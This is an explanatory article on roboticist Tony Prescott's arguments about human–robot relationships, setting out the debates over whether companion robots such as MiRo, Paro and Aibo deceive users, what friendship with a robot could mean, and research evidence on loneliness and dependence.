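# Tony Prescott on the benefits and risks of human–robot relationships and companion robots

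## What does Tony Prescott mean by a relationship with a robot?

Some people grow fond of the robots they live and work with, which may talk, respond to touch or behave like pets. Researchers in human–robot interaction have long disagreed about whether such a bond can be good for the person who forms it. Tony Prescott, Professor of Cognitive Robotics at the University of Sheffield in England, thinks people can have worthwhile relationships with robots. He argues that we should judge such a relationship by its effects on the people involved, regardless of what kind of thing a robot is. *Are friends electric?* (Prescott and Robillard, 2020), a review article he wrote with Julie Robillard, a neuroscientist at the University of British Columbia, gives the fullest statement of this case.

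### Prescott's work and his commercial interest

Prescott studied psychology at Edinburgh and artificial intelligence at Aberdeen, then did a doctorate in machine learning at Sheffield, according to the University of Sheffield's staff profile, *Professor Tony Prescott*. Much of his research uses robots to test theories about brains. He has modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help an animal choose between competing actions, and helped build Scratchbot and Shrewbot, robots that explore their surroundings with artificial whiskers. In 2012 he led a European working group on the societal impacts of robotics, according to Robohub's short biography, *Tony Prescott*.

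MiRo, a small animal-like robot with long ears, blinking eyes and a wagging tail, combines Prescott's brain research with his interest in companionship. In *MiRo*, Prescott, Mitchinson and Conran (2017) describe a machine with six senses and three processors, which correspond to the spinal cord, brainstem and forebrain. The highest processor is slower and more sophisticated than the lowest, and a selection system modelled on the brain picks one behaviour when several compete. MiRo approaches things that move and make noise, usually people, and responds to stroking with animal-like sounds, movements and coloured lights. Critics say companion robots in general are deceptive, and the designers made MiRo look "clearly a robot (in order to avoid deception)". In their experience, people of all ages still treated it much like a pet.

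MiRo is also a product, made by Consequential Robotics, a company that Prescott co-founded. In his paper with Robillard, he declared that he was a director and shareholder of both Consequential Robotics and Cyberselves Universal, which develops tools for programming robots. He appears to remain a director of Consequential Robotics. The company's entry in the British company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for CONSEQUENTIAL ROBOTICS LIMITED (09299166)*, lists him as an active director, appointed in May 2016. The list of officers does not show whether he still owns shares.

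His writing on relationships with robots runs from a conference paper of 2013 on attachment to the 2024 book *The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, which has a chapter on living with AI. In between came an article called *Robots are not just tools*, a report on social care (both 2017), the paper with Robillard, and a piece for general readers, Prescott (2021), in *Will humans and robots ever be friends?*

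### Social robots, companion robots and relationships

Prescott and Robillard define a social robot as one that interacts and communicates with people by showing social behaviour and following social norms. The humanoid robots Pepper and Nao do this in customer service and education. A companion robot is a social robot meant to give company or comfort over time. Examples are Sony's robot dog Aibo, MiRo, and Paro, a robot seal developed to calm residents of care facilities. A Pepper that greets shoppers is therefore a social robot but not a companion robot. Chatbots that people use for company, often called AI companions, have no body, and findings about them do not necessarily apply to robots.

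Prescott and Robillard define a relationship broadly. One arises whenever one individual or entity influences another, or when each influences the other. It doesn't require feelings on both sides. They count admiration for a celebrity as a relationship, although it runs one way, and they note that people value their relationships with cars and wedding rings. They also see a relationship as something that begins, is maintained through repeated exchanges, and can break down.

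This definition is so broad that it would be hard to deny that people have relationships with robots. That shows very little, however, since a person could also have such a relationship with a kettle. The remaining dispute is about which kinds of relationship people have with robots, how deep they go, and whether they do any good.

### Do people really bond with robots?

People can become attached to robots that were not built for companionship. Prescott and Robillard cite a 2007 study by Sung and colleagues, who found emotional attachment among owners of robot vacuum cleaners, and Julie Carpenter's 2015 book on soldiers who grew attached to the bomb-disposal robots they worked with. Neither kind of robot has a face or voice designed to win affection, so manufacturers' tricks cannot be the only cause of the attachment.

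Aibo, by contrast, was a pet from the start. Sony launched it in 1999, discontinued it in 2006 and stopped servicing it in 2014. In 2015 a Buddhist temple in Japan held a ceremony for Aibo dogs that were about to be dismantled. Priests in Japan routinely do the same for dead pets, and Prescott and Robillard read the ritual as a sign of significant attachment. In *Towards Robot-Assisted Therapy*, a doctoral thesis that Prescott supervised, Collins (2016) adds that many owners took their broken Aibos to Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee who had noticed how sad the breakdowns made people. Some owners could not keep a live animal because they had allergies or ran restaurants.

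This is good evidence that such bonds occur, but not of how common or strong they are, because the owners who seek out a temple or a specialist repairer are presumably the most devoted. Collins calls the evidence that people bond with robots as strongly as with living things "anecdotal". The thesis also reports a 2014 study by Huang and Gillan of people who built Lego robots for tournaments and later took them apart. The more time and effort the builders put in, the more affection they felt. This is a correlation, so effort may create affection, or people may work harder on a robot they already like. Either way, people can feel affection for a robot much as they do for something they have made.

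### People, animals and objects

A person's bond with a robot can be compared with the bonds people form with other people, pets and objects. In *Attachment to assistive technology*, Collins, Millings and Prescott (2013) made this comparison for devices that help people with daily life. They started from the premise that how people use such devices depends on how they relate to them, and they hoped to arrive at a taxonomy that would help designers. Collins later set out the comparison at length.

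For bonds with people, the yardstick is attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain why infants stay close to their caregivers. Full attachment has four hallmarks:

- the attached person seeks to be near the other;
- separation causes distress;
- the attached person turns to the other for comfort under stress (a "safe haven");
- knowing that the other is available gives the person confidence to explore (a "secure base").

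Collins found it difficult to imagine any robot of the time meeting all four hallmarks, though one might meet some of them. The Aibo owners' grief fits the hallmark of separation distress, but a funeral doesn't show whether an owner turned to the dog when frightened, or was bolder away from home because the dog was there to return to.

Pets are a closer match because people own them, as they own robots, yet pets respond in a way that most possessions do not. Objects are also relevant because attachment to a possession can come from a bond with another person. People cherish mementos of those they love, and a phone can matter to its owner because of the people they reach with it. A robot that connected an older man to his daughter by video might gain some of its value in the same way. Collins concluded that social robots had most in common with animals, although where any particular robot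 fitted would depend heavily on how people used it.

The thesis also tested part of this thinking. If bonds with robots resemble bonds with people, a person's usual style of attachment might shape how they behave with a robot. In an experiment with the robot seal Paro, attachment style did not predict how participants touched the robot. But their "felt security", a questionnaire measure of feeling cared for, esteemed, loved and safe, rose after the interaction, and it rose more in those who spent more of the time touching Paro in intimate ways, such as stroking it. This is evidence that a robot can comfort someone, but a change in feeling across one interaction is much weaker evidence of a relationship.

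In *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, Rabb, Law and colleagues describe the 2013 paper as the first attempt they know of to build a robust framework for attachment to robots. Their own framework treats attachment as a spectrum rather than as something simply present or absent. Strong attachment shows all four hallmarks to a high degree, while weak attachment shows only a few, or all of them faintly. They also complain that robotics researchers use the word "attachment" loosely. Many borrow a definition from design research, in which attachment is the sum of good experiences with an object, and then interpret their results as if they had found the bond that psychologists study. The complaint seems fair, and it applies to some of the evidence above. People do become fond of vacuum cleaners, but without signs of the other hallmarks, that fondness belongs near the weak end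 of the spectrum.

### Four dimensions of a relationship

Attachment is no help with a robot that a customer meets for two minutes. For a wider map, Prescott and Robillard turned to a 1976 study by Wish, Deutsch and Kaplan, who analysed people's ratings of twenty-five typical relationships between two people. They used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that places items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. The researcher then works out what the axes of the map mean. Wish and colleagues found four:

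- cooperative and friendly, or competitive and hostile;
- intense, or superficial;
- socioemotional and informal, or task-oriented and formal;
- equal, or unequal.

Prescott and Robillard see more ethical risk in relationships with robots that are competitive, intense or socioemotional, and in those where power is equal or favours the robot. They do not argue for each point separately, but the reasons are easy to infer. A competitive robot works against its user's interests. An intense relationship takes up more of a person's time and feeling, so more goes wrong if it fails. The success of a socioemotional robot lies in the user's state of mind, which is harder to check than whether a task-oriented robot has found the right shelf. When the user does not hold more power than the robot, they may be unable to end the exchange easily, which would be a simple protection against all these problems.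 A relationship with a robot is therefore safer when the human is in charge, even though people value equality in their friends.

Their own example is a customer-assistance robot, which they place at the safe end of all four dimensions. They do not place a live-in companion, but the scheme extends easily to one, such as a talking robot that shares a home with an older person who otherwise lives alone.

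| Dimension | Shop-assistant robot | Live-in companion robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative or competitive | Cooperative: it helps the customer find something | Cooperative in intent, but less so if its maker profits from keeping the user engaged |
| Intense or superficial | Superficial: a few minutes, perhaps never repeated | Intense: daily contact, possibly for years |
| Socioemotional or task-oriented | Task-oriented | Mainly socioemotional, even if it also gives reminders |
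| Equal or unequal | Unequal in the customer's favour: the customer starts and ends the exchange | Formally in the user's favour, but less so if the user comes to depend on it or cannot switch it off |

The companion carries more risk on at least two dimensions, intensity and emotional content, and a designer cannot remove these because they are what make it a companion. The other two dimensions allow more choice, because a company can decide what the robot is designed to get from its user and how easily the user can stop it.

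Wish and colleagues studied pairs of people, but a relationship with a robot also involves the company that makes and maintains it. When Sony stopped servicing its robot dog Aibo, owners lost some control over whether the relationship could continue, even though the dogs had gained no power over them. The scheme's "equal or unequal" dimension would miss this loss of control if it were applied only to the person and the robot.

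### Robots that talked better than they understood

In 2020, Prescott and Robillard judged that social robots were far better at producing speech than at understanding what was going on around them. A robot could sound like an adult but understand less of its situation than a two-year-old. Children usually understand before they can speak, so people naturally take fluent speech as a sign of understanding, and this misled them about robots.

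The two authors suggested keeping spoken conversation to settings with a clear purpose, such as a shop counter. They also suggested making the robot less expressive, so that its behaviour would not lead people to expect more than it could do. They favoured animal-like designs for this reason. Such a robot can give company while saying almost nothing, and people expect less of it than of a humanoid. Prescott and colleagues had designed MiRo on similar grounds, believing that the technology of 2017 could already achieve the social intelligence of an animal. Sebastian Conran, another founder of the company, told Science News Explores, in *Can a robot ever become your friend?*, that MiRo-E, a version of the robot, acts happy when someone strokes it, but will "glow red and run away" from a loud, angry voice.

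The argument is sensible, though Prescott's company sells the kind of robot it supports. People can still read too much into a quiet robot, seeing a fairly complicated emotion in a few movements. UBC Magazine describes an older person who met a robot called Kiwi. It came over, gesturing and blinking as if it wanted to be picked up, and the person told the robot it was jealous.

The 2020 judgement is out of date as a description of what robots can do. Prescott and Robillard expected the imbalance to shrink as robots became better at using context, and in conversation it has. Large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text, can follow an open-ended conversation, work out an indirect request and keep track of what someone said earlier. A robot of 2025 or 2026 that runs on one does not need a narrow script, and the comparison with a two-year-old no longer fits its grasp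 of dialogue. Related models interpret camera images and turn spoken instructions into movement, although robots' physical skill still lags behind their conversation.

This weakens one argument for quiet, animal-like companions, since a designer no longer has to keep a robot quiet to hide how little it understands. The argument that quiet companions are less risky may have become stronger. Prescott and Robillard marked more intense and more emotional relationships as riskier, and a robot that can discuss a bereavement invites a relationship that is more of both than one that wags its tail does. Companies already sell friendship based only on conversation. *I don't want an AI friend!*, a 2025 column in Prospect, discusses "Friend", a wearable AI device advertised as never bailing on dinner plans. Friend has no robot body, so it isn't a test of Paro or MiRo, but a companion robot with a language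 model could be sold with the same promise.

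## Is it deceptive to offer people a robot as a companion or friend?

Robots such as Paro and MiRo feel nothing for their owners, yet their designers give them the sounds and movements of an animal that might. Many critics call this deception. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, make the charge at length in an article on robots for older people. Their argument has five steps:

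1. Robots cannot love, befriend or care about anyone. At best they simulate it.
2. Manufacturers encourage people to respond as if the feelings were real.
3. People who feel cared for by a robot do so because they believe, perhaps unconsciously, that it has feelings.
4. This false belief harms them, even if it makes them happier.
5. Anyone who gives people robots for company therefore intends a deception that harms them, and kind motives don't excuse it.

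To support the first step, Sparrow and Sparrow point out that we comfort people by taking their hand or crying with them. They argue that these gestures make sense only from a creature that shares human frailty and knows what death means. They would see nothing wrong with robot friends if robots ever acquired real feelings.

The fourth step rests mainly on what people want. Most of us want to be loved, and just believing we are loved would not satisfy us. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user a convincing illusion of a better life, and most people say they would refuse to enter it. The last step comes from Kant's idea that manipulating people, even to make them happy, treats them as objects.

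The third step looks weakest because it is a claim about psychology. Someone might enjoy a robot while knowing exactly what it is. Sparrow and Sparrow admit this, but they compare the enjoyment to that of an interesting view from a window, which is pleasant but no substitute for human contact. They offer no evidence for the comparison.

Other critics raise different objections. In *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, Coggins (2025) reports that Sherry Turkle, who has long studied how people respond to sociable machines, holds that users often wrongly believe the machines need their care. Prescott and Robillard cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who accused manufacturers of "false advertising" for designing robots to trigger social and emotional responses. They also cite Alexis Elder, who describes relationships with robots as counterfeit. Honest marketing might answer Dennett's objection,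 but it would not answer Elder's, because knowing that a relationship is counterfeit does not make it worth more.

### Bryson's worry about obligations

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson separately objects that people who bond with robots may come to feel that they owe the robots something. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that we should think of robots as servants we own. (She used "slaves" to mean servants, and said that no human being should be dehumanised.) People have limited time and attention for relationships, and whatever they spend on a robot they cannot spend on each other. A robot is also a tempting substitute because its owner can switch it off or delete an embarrassing moment from its memory. She allowed that an isolated person might benefit from becoming too involved with a robot, as isolated older people do from keeping dogs.

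We might one day have real obligations to robots, and Bryson wants designers to prevent that. Bryson argues that since people own robots, and owning persons is wrong, nobody should build a robot that is a person. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

This objection does not depend on deception, because an owner could know that a robot feels nothing and still feel guilty about leaving it alone. Owners have no real obligations to today's companion robots, but they can feel that they do and spend money as a result. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, gives the example of someone who hires a house sitter to keep a robot from being lonely.

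### Are robots "just tools"?

The principles in that title came out of a 2010 meeting organised by two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Bryson and her co-authors put the five principles online in 2011 and later in print, as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). Under the fourth principle, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and should keep a robot's machine nature transparent. The authors were concerned that once an owner was attached to a robot, its manufacturer could claim that the robot had needs and charge for meeting them. As a safeguard, they wanted owners to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, perhaps by looking the robot up in a register.

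This is much milder than Sparrow and Sparrow's charge. Boden and colleagues count "a form of companionship" for people who cannot keep pets among the great promises of robotics, and they allow a robot to give an impression of intelligence. Prescott's article for The Conversation makes them sound stricter than they are. He wrote that these researchers consider human–robot companionship an oxymoron and think it dishonest to market robots as social, but the principles contain neither claim.

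Prescott has a better case against their wording. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) points out that they move from calling robots "multi-use tools" to calling them "just tools". Few people would dispute the first description, but the second rules out a robot also being something else, such as a companion. Prescott thinks this turns a fact about most current robots into a claim about what robots must be. Scientists still argue about what emotion and intelligence are in humans, so he sees no reason to assume that machines could never have them.

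Bryson's commentary for the same 2016 workshop contains an answer to this. Bryson says the principles recommend good practice for the present and do not try to settle what is possible. The phrase "just tools" also comes from a passage on legal responsibility, whose point is that a court should blame a person and never the robot. Prescott is right that the wording overreaches, but correcting it would not answer the charge that companion robots are deceptive, because that charge depends only on today's robots feeling nothing. According to Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, the workshop, which Prescott chaired, agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending.

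Prescott also doubts the principles' assumption that people will see a robot as a tool if its machine nature is plain. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple geometric shapes. Viewers described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, even though nobody had tricked them into thinking the shapes were alive.

To explain how this can happen, Prescott uses Dennett's account of three "stances", or ways of making sense of something. From the physical stance, a robot will fall over if it tips too far. From the design stance, its face is shaped as it is because an engineer wanted it to smile. From the intentional stance, it is listening because it wants to help. Later philosophers added a phenomenal stance, which treats a thing as having inner experience. People can hold several of these stances at once. Some evidence suggests that they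 attribute beliefs and goals to robots more readily than experiences, so a man who says his robot dog "wants" to play need not think it feels anything.

Prescott then sets out four ways in which what robots are could combine with how people see them:

| What robots are | How people see them | Ethical issue |
|---|---|---|
| Just tools | Just tools, unless a deceptive design misleads them | The responsibilities of makers and users, and the risk of deception |
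| Just tools | As having significant psychological capacities, however obvious the machinery | People may value their relationships with robots, or believe that robots suffer when they don't |
| Things with some significant psychological capacities | Just tools | People could cause suffering, or create a new class of minds, without realising it |
| Things with some significant human-like capacities | As having those capacities | How people should live alongside such robots |

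Prescott places the EPSRC principles in the top row and criticizes them for ignoring the other rows. The companion robots now on sale belong in the second row, so the case for them doesn't depend on machine consciousness. Deception is still a concern, because a company that knows its customers will overestimate a robot, whatever the label says, can exploit that mistake.

Transparency also makes some difference. Prescott and Robillard describe a 2017 study, which Prescott co-wrote, of an expressive humanoid robot called Zeno. Children were more likely to rate Zeno as "like a machine" when they saw the operator press a button on its chest than when a hidden command triggered the same behaviour. Designers evidently have some control over what people believe about a robot, although a visible button may not be enough to make people see a companion as a tool.

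### Toys, theatre and bonds that already exist

In *Are friends electric?*, Prescott and Robillard give three replies to the critics. Dolls and cuddly toys also invite affection, and few people object to them. Audiences enjoy plays and films without accusing the actors of lying, because they can suspend disbelief and still know what they are watching. People already care about robots, so tolerance requires us to respect these feelings and not stigmatise the people who have them.

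Comparing companion robots to toys is helpful up to a point. A child who plays with a doll does all the pretending and can stop, but a robot that whimpers when its owner walks away adds to the pretence at a moment its designer chose.

Theatre is a better comparison because it suggests that comfort need not depend on false belief. If people can cry over a character they know to be fictional, they can presumably take comfort from a robot they know to be a machine. Bryson, a critic of bonds with robots, agrees. Some roboticists had told her that their robots could not relieve loneliness without deceiving people. She thought this unlikely, given how strongly people respond to fiction, and said that experiments should settle it. If she and Prescott are right, designers have little excuse for hiding what a robot is.

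Prescott and Robillard's appeal to tolerance is not enough to support their case. Tolerance is a good reason not to mock the owners who held funerals for their Aibo dogs, but it does little to justify selling robots to people who haven't yet formed such a bond. They add that our capacity to care about things that cannot care back may be worth celebrating. That may be so, but it doesn't address Bryson's worry about what people lose by caring for robots, which they answer only with early evidence that robots can also help people connect with each other.

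A broader disagreement underlies these replies. On what Prescott and Robillard call the essentialist view, whether a robot can be a social partner depends on what kind of thing it is. They and the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh, David Gunkel and John Danaher prefer a relational view, which focuses on the pattern of interaction between person and robot, and its consequences. Prescott and Robillard note that fixed ideas about people's essential nature, such as stereotypes, often cause harm. The analogy is weak because a stereotype misrepresents the person, whereas it is true that no companion robot on the market feels anything.

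How well the relational view handles deception depends on what counts as a consequence. Suppose an owner is happy only because she believes her robot loves her. If only her feelings count, the relationship is good, but then so is life in Nozick's experience machine. If being deceived is itself bad for her, the deception counts as a harm, which greater benefits might outweigh. The second reading seems easier to defend, but it gives up the idea that what a robot is doesn't matter, since her belief is false only because of what the robot is.

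### When a person cannot tell that the robot is a machine

A woman with dementia might believe her robot cat is alive, and Prescott and Robillard acknowledge that such confusion happens. The comparisons with theatre and toys fail here because she cannot step back and see the cat as a machine, as someone suspending disbelief can. Respect for her bond with the cat still matters, since correcting her every morning might be cruel, but it bears on how her family should behave once she has the cat, not on whether they should buy it.

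The Ethics Centre notes that some people think her belief shouldn't matter if it comforts her. But the same belief could distress her, for instance if she thought the cat was starving, or found it "dead" with a flat battery. Human carers already tell what specialists call therapeutic lies. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* gives the example of a person who asks where their dead parent is and is told by the carer that the parent will come tomorrow. The 2023 paper adds that better language models will make it easier for robots to tell such lies. A carer can judge from day to day whether a lie is still kind, but a robot cat gives the same impression every day, so somebody else has to keep checking whether the deception is still kind.

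Prescott addressed dementia directly in *Addressing the ethics of telepresence applications through end-user engagement* (Robillard, Goldman and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote. The paper responds to an ethics review of the Care Coach, an animal-like figure on a screen through which a human stranger talks to an older person. The reviewers wanted the figure to look like a robot and to stop expressing affection. Robillard and colleagues thought such rules might be misguided without evidence that the animal-like look deceives and harms people. Emotional responses can also be useful. A computerised assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease was better at prompting them to wash their hands correctly when it adapted to their emotions.

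They also called for research into what older people think of deception. If deception proved incompatible with these people's values, users would have to understand and accept, "on an ongoing basis", who or what controls a device. A person with advanced dementia cannot do this, so by their own reasoning the findings matter a great deal.

Robillard helped supply part of it. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) surveyed an online panel run from a university in Oregon. They emailed 2,434 volunteers in June 2020, received 1,082 completed surveys and analysed 825, excluding the rest mainly for missing data. Respondents were 25 to 88 years old, with an average age of 64. The survey showed them pictures of two talking companion devices and asked how comfortable they would be, if they had dementia, with their main supporter letting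 them believe an artificial companion was human.

- Very uncomfortable: 43.6%
- Somewhat uncomfortable: 25.7%
- Somewhat comfortable: 21.9%
- Very comfortable: 8.8%

Of the respondents, 69.3% were uncomfortable. Women and older respondents were less comfortable than men and younger ones, while people who were highly confident with computers were more comfortable. A history of memory problems made no clear difference. Most respondents (68.7%) also doubted that a talking companion would make them feel less lonely, and one wrote that such devices offer "the illusion of intimacy without actual intimacy".

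The result counts against telling people with dementia that a machine is a person. It is weaker evidence about robot pets, because mistaking a chatty device for a human is a bigger error than mistaking a robot cat for a live one, and the survey did not cover cats. None of the respondents was known to have dementia, and several found it hard to guess how they would feel if they did. Sixteen expected that by then they would not mind or would have no opinion. The panel was also about 95% white and unusually well educated.

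Sparrow and Sparrow had proposed a more thorough test, a "deliberative poll" in which older people would question both roboticists and critics before voting. They would choose between robots and realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from human carers. Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that older people would reject most of the proposed uses. The Oregon survey was less thorough, but nearly a third of its respondents were comfortable with even a strong form of deception. Since opinion is so divided, it would make sense to ask people while they are well and record what they want, instead of imposing one rule on everybody.

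### Does a companion have to be a true friend?

Elder's charge that relationships with robots are counterfeit assumes some standard for a genuine relationship. Philosophers often take this standard from Aristotle, who distinguished three kinds of friendship. Friends of utility help each other to get things, and friends of pleasure enjoy each other's company. Friends of virtue wish each other well, admire each other and share values, and Aristotle considered only their friendship perfect. Several writers accept that a robot could be a friend of utility or pleasure but say it could never be a friend of virtue.

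Danaher disagrees and thinks the obstacles are technical, as Prescott and Robillard explain. He argues that we judge human friends by how they behave, since we cannot look inside their minds, and that we should judge robots the same way. On this view, a robot that behaved well enough for long enough could be a friend in Aristotle's highest sense.

Prescott and Robillard question whether friendship requires equality and shared values. Many valuable relationships are unequal, including those between carers and the people they look after. Companion animals are not our equals and do not share our values, yet people hold them up as models of loyal friendship. They also mention a Buddhist account that defines friendship by its duties: to be generous, speak kindly, act for the other's welfare, and be reciprocal, impartial and honest. People find these duties hard to keep up, but Prescott and Robillard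 think engineers could program a robot to fulfil them.

Friendship with animals shows that friends don't have to be equals, but not that friendship can do without feeling, because a dog presumably enjoys its owner's company. Sparrow and Sparrow add that animals make inconvenient demands of their own, and that this is part of what makes life with them absorbing. A robot pet lacks that independence if its owner can pause it whenever it becomes a nuisance, but if its owner can't pause it, it loses much of its advertised convenience.

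The Buddhist list raises a different problem because it includes honesty. A robot programmed to say "I missed you" speaks kindly but breaks the duty of honesty. Its makers could leave out such lines so that it kept every duty on the list, but that would mean accepting much of what the critics ask for.

Thomasin Coggins, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rejects friendship with robots on other grounds. Coggins is responding to Danaher, Coeckelbergh and Maartje de Graaf, who draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people perform roles for one another. They argue that human friends also perform, for example by laughing at a dull joke, so a robot that performs friendship convincingly can be a friend.

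Coggins replies that people make friends when they stop performing. The main example is a gay man who passes as straight at work and decides to come out to a colleague he trusts. By telling the truth about his life, he takes a risk and invites the colleague to know him as a friend would. Coggins argues that every friendship requires some true disclosure of this sort. A robot has had no experiences, so it has no life story to disclose, and anything it says about its past is fiction.

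Prescott suggested in 2017 that he might bond with a robot because it could remember and discuss experiences they had shared. For Coggins that would not be enough, because the robot could keep an accurate record of a walk with Prescott but would not have experienced it.

The article's title recalls *Are friends electric?*, but Coggins cites neither Prescott nor Robillard, and the main argument largely doesn't apply to their view. They claim only that a relationship with a robot can be worth having even if it isn't true friendship. A relationship with a dog can be worth having too, though a dog can't tell its owner about its puppyhood either. The argument does count against Prescott's bolder remark in The Conversation that some friendships with robots are "directly comparable" to those between humans.

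Coggins's points about privacy are harder for Prescott to avoid, because they concern what happens to people. Someone who takes a robot for a friend will confide in it, and many robots send what they hear to their manufacturers. Coggins thinks that even a robot that kept every secret would do wrong by drawing out confidences meant for someone who cares. The risk is small with a robot seal that cannot understand speech, but much greater with a talking companion that asks its owner about personal events such as a funeral.

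## Do companion robots reduce loneliness, and can people grow too dependent on them?

Loneliness is the feeling of having less social connection than one wants. In his 2024 book, *The Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Prescott describes how it can reinforce itself. Isolation lowers people's self-esteem, which discourages them from seeking company and isolates them further. In the publisher's announcement of the book, *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Cure Loneliness, Says Expert*, he suggests that an artificial companion could help break this cycle by "scaffolding feelings of self-worth" (supporting people as they build confidence) and by helping them maintain or improve their social skills. They might then find company among people as well as machines.

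If Prescott is right, users should become less lonely and more confident, and after a while they should see more of other people. Someone who feels better every evening but still sees nobody hasn't left the cycle. His claim covers AI companions with or without bodies, so researchers can test it with both robots and chatbots.

### What researchers have found with robots

Prescott's paper with Robillard came out before the book and made a wider set of claims. Prescott and Robillard listed five overlapping benefits of social robots:

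- physical comfort;
- emotional comfort;
- social interaction with the robot itself;
- scaffolding of contact with other people;
- modelling of useful behaviour, such as taking medication or doing exercises.

They cite a 2008 study by Banks, Willoughby and Banks in which Aibo reduced loneliness among people in residential care about as much as a living dog did. This is encouraging, but the study concerned animal-assisted therapy, so it compared Aibo with a therapy dog, not with a pet that someone had lived with for years.

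Most of the evidence on comfort is about mood. In a randomised pilot trial, 54 children met a robot bear, a version of the same bear on a tablet, or an ordinary plush bear. Those who met the robot expressed more joy and were more agreeable, but a person was operating it remotely, so the trial provides little evidence of what a robot could do alone. In another study, children played with MiRo-e, which Prescott's company makes, and with a living therapy dog. They touched both but spent more time with the robot, perhaps out of affection or perhaps out of curiosity about an unfamiliar machine.

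Having a body seems to matter. Prescott and Robillard describe a review of 38 experiments in which robots influenced people more, and drew more favourable responses, when they were in the room than on a screen. This is a good reason to be careful about applying results from chatbots to robots.

The findings closest to Prescott's later argument concern contact between people. In a community of older adults, robots prompted conversations between residents and drew them into the shared space. Paro encouraged people with dementia to interact in groups. In these settings, the robot gave people something to talk about, much as a dog does in a park. The book describes a different process, in which a companion builds the confidence of someone who is alone. A robot that gets residents talking in a lounge might not have that effect on a person living alone.

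Reviews are less encouraging than the individual studies. One covered 95 studies of social robots and older people, most of which reported that robots could improve positive emotions such as calm and satisfaction. Only nine reported an effect on relationships, and only two of those reported less loneliness. The other studies may not have measured these effects, but two studies out of 95 are a thin basis for claiming that robots reduce loneliness.

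A second review covered only randomised trials, which assign people to a robot or a comparison by chance and so can show what the robot itself caused. Some trials found improvements in loneliness, anxiety, agitation and stress, but a meta-analysis of the pooled results found no robust effect. Robots may still help, since a handful of small or dissimilar trials can hide a real benefit. But when Prescott and Robillard wrote, the pooled evidence had not confirmed the positive results of single studies. They reported this plainly, along with both reviews' calls for more rigorous research.

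### Dependence, loss and the displacement of other people

Prescott and Robillard consider three worries from their critics: that bonds with robots could undermine people's capacity for secure attachment, that people could come to prefer robots because they are easier company, and, from Bryson, that robots take up time and feeling that would otherwise go to other people. They accept that closeness over a long period tends to deepen a bond, which increases the risks as well as the possible benefits. They are most cautious about children, especially where a robot might take over part of a parent's role.

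They answer these worries with early evidence that robots can teach social skills, bring people together and support self-worth. They also note that people can become over-dependent on streaming services, social media and smartphones. They say many warnings are slippery-slope arguments, which start from a modest use of robots and end with robots replacing human contact almost entirely, and that anyone who predicts that outcome should explain each step leading to it. Even Bryson concluded in a 2010 article that robot nannies were no more dangerous than other objects and childcare practices already in use.

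It is fair to ask for a causal chain. The comparison with smartphones is less reassuring, because a risk is no smaller when other products also carry it. A lonely person who already spends part of the evening on social media might also be the most likely to spend the rest of it with a robot.

Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) took a Pepper robot to two retirement villages to see whether older people become attached to a robot over time, a study they describe in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*. They analysed results from fourteen people aged 61 to 90. Each person had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which Pepper told them about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. An experimenter prompted the robot when it was time to move on. Ten participants met both a neutral Pepper and one that expressed emotion through its voice, head and arms, while the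 other four met only the neutral one.

Five people had a low level of attachment, seven a medium level and two a high level. Attachment did not change significantly, although the researchers had expected it to grow. The two highly attached people already scored high after four short sessions, and their scores stayed high. They also reported more trust in the robot than people with low attachment (3.75 against 2.75 on a five-point scale). Van Maris and colleagues thought these two might be at risk of relying on it too much. Four participants said they would miss Pepper, including two who had scored low on attachment. The researchers suggested that those two might miss the whole experience more than the robot.

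These results are not very reassuring. Thirteen participants had a partner and said they were not lonely, so the study largely missed the people companion robots are supposed to help. A short lecture on the Statue of Zeus also has little in common with companionship. The questionnaire came from research on attachment to consumer products, the kind of borrowing that Rabb and colleagues criticised. The study does suggest that an average can hide a few people who bond quickly, and robot sellers would need to look out for them.

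No one in the study lost a robot they had lived with, either. The researchers gave participants contact details in case they wanted to see Pepper again, because they thought it unethical to study attachment and then remove the robot. Commercial robots come with no such promise. Sony, for example, stopped repairing its Aibo robot dogs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesizes that several traits of AI companions could cause harm, including their vulnerability to being withdrawn as products, the lack of a natural end point to the relationship, and their ability to make users feel protective of them. The last of these resembles Bryson's worry about obligations.

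### Do conversations with a chatbot make people less lonely?

Chatbots are easier to study than robots because researchers can give one to hundreds of people at once. They also let researchers directly test whether supportive conversation can relieve loneliness.

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), led a randomised trial with 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left old friends and not yet made new ones. The trial assigned each student to one daily task for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI "friend" called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Li's team designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a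 Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around nine percent. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did.

Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling, but these moments of relief did not reduce their loneliness over time. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words cannot explain the result. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and students were more likely to respond with care to a person than to the chatbot.

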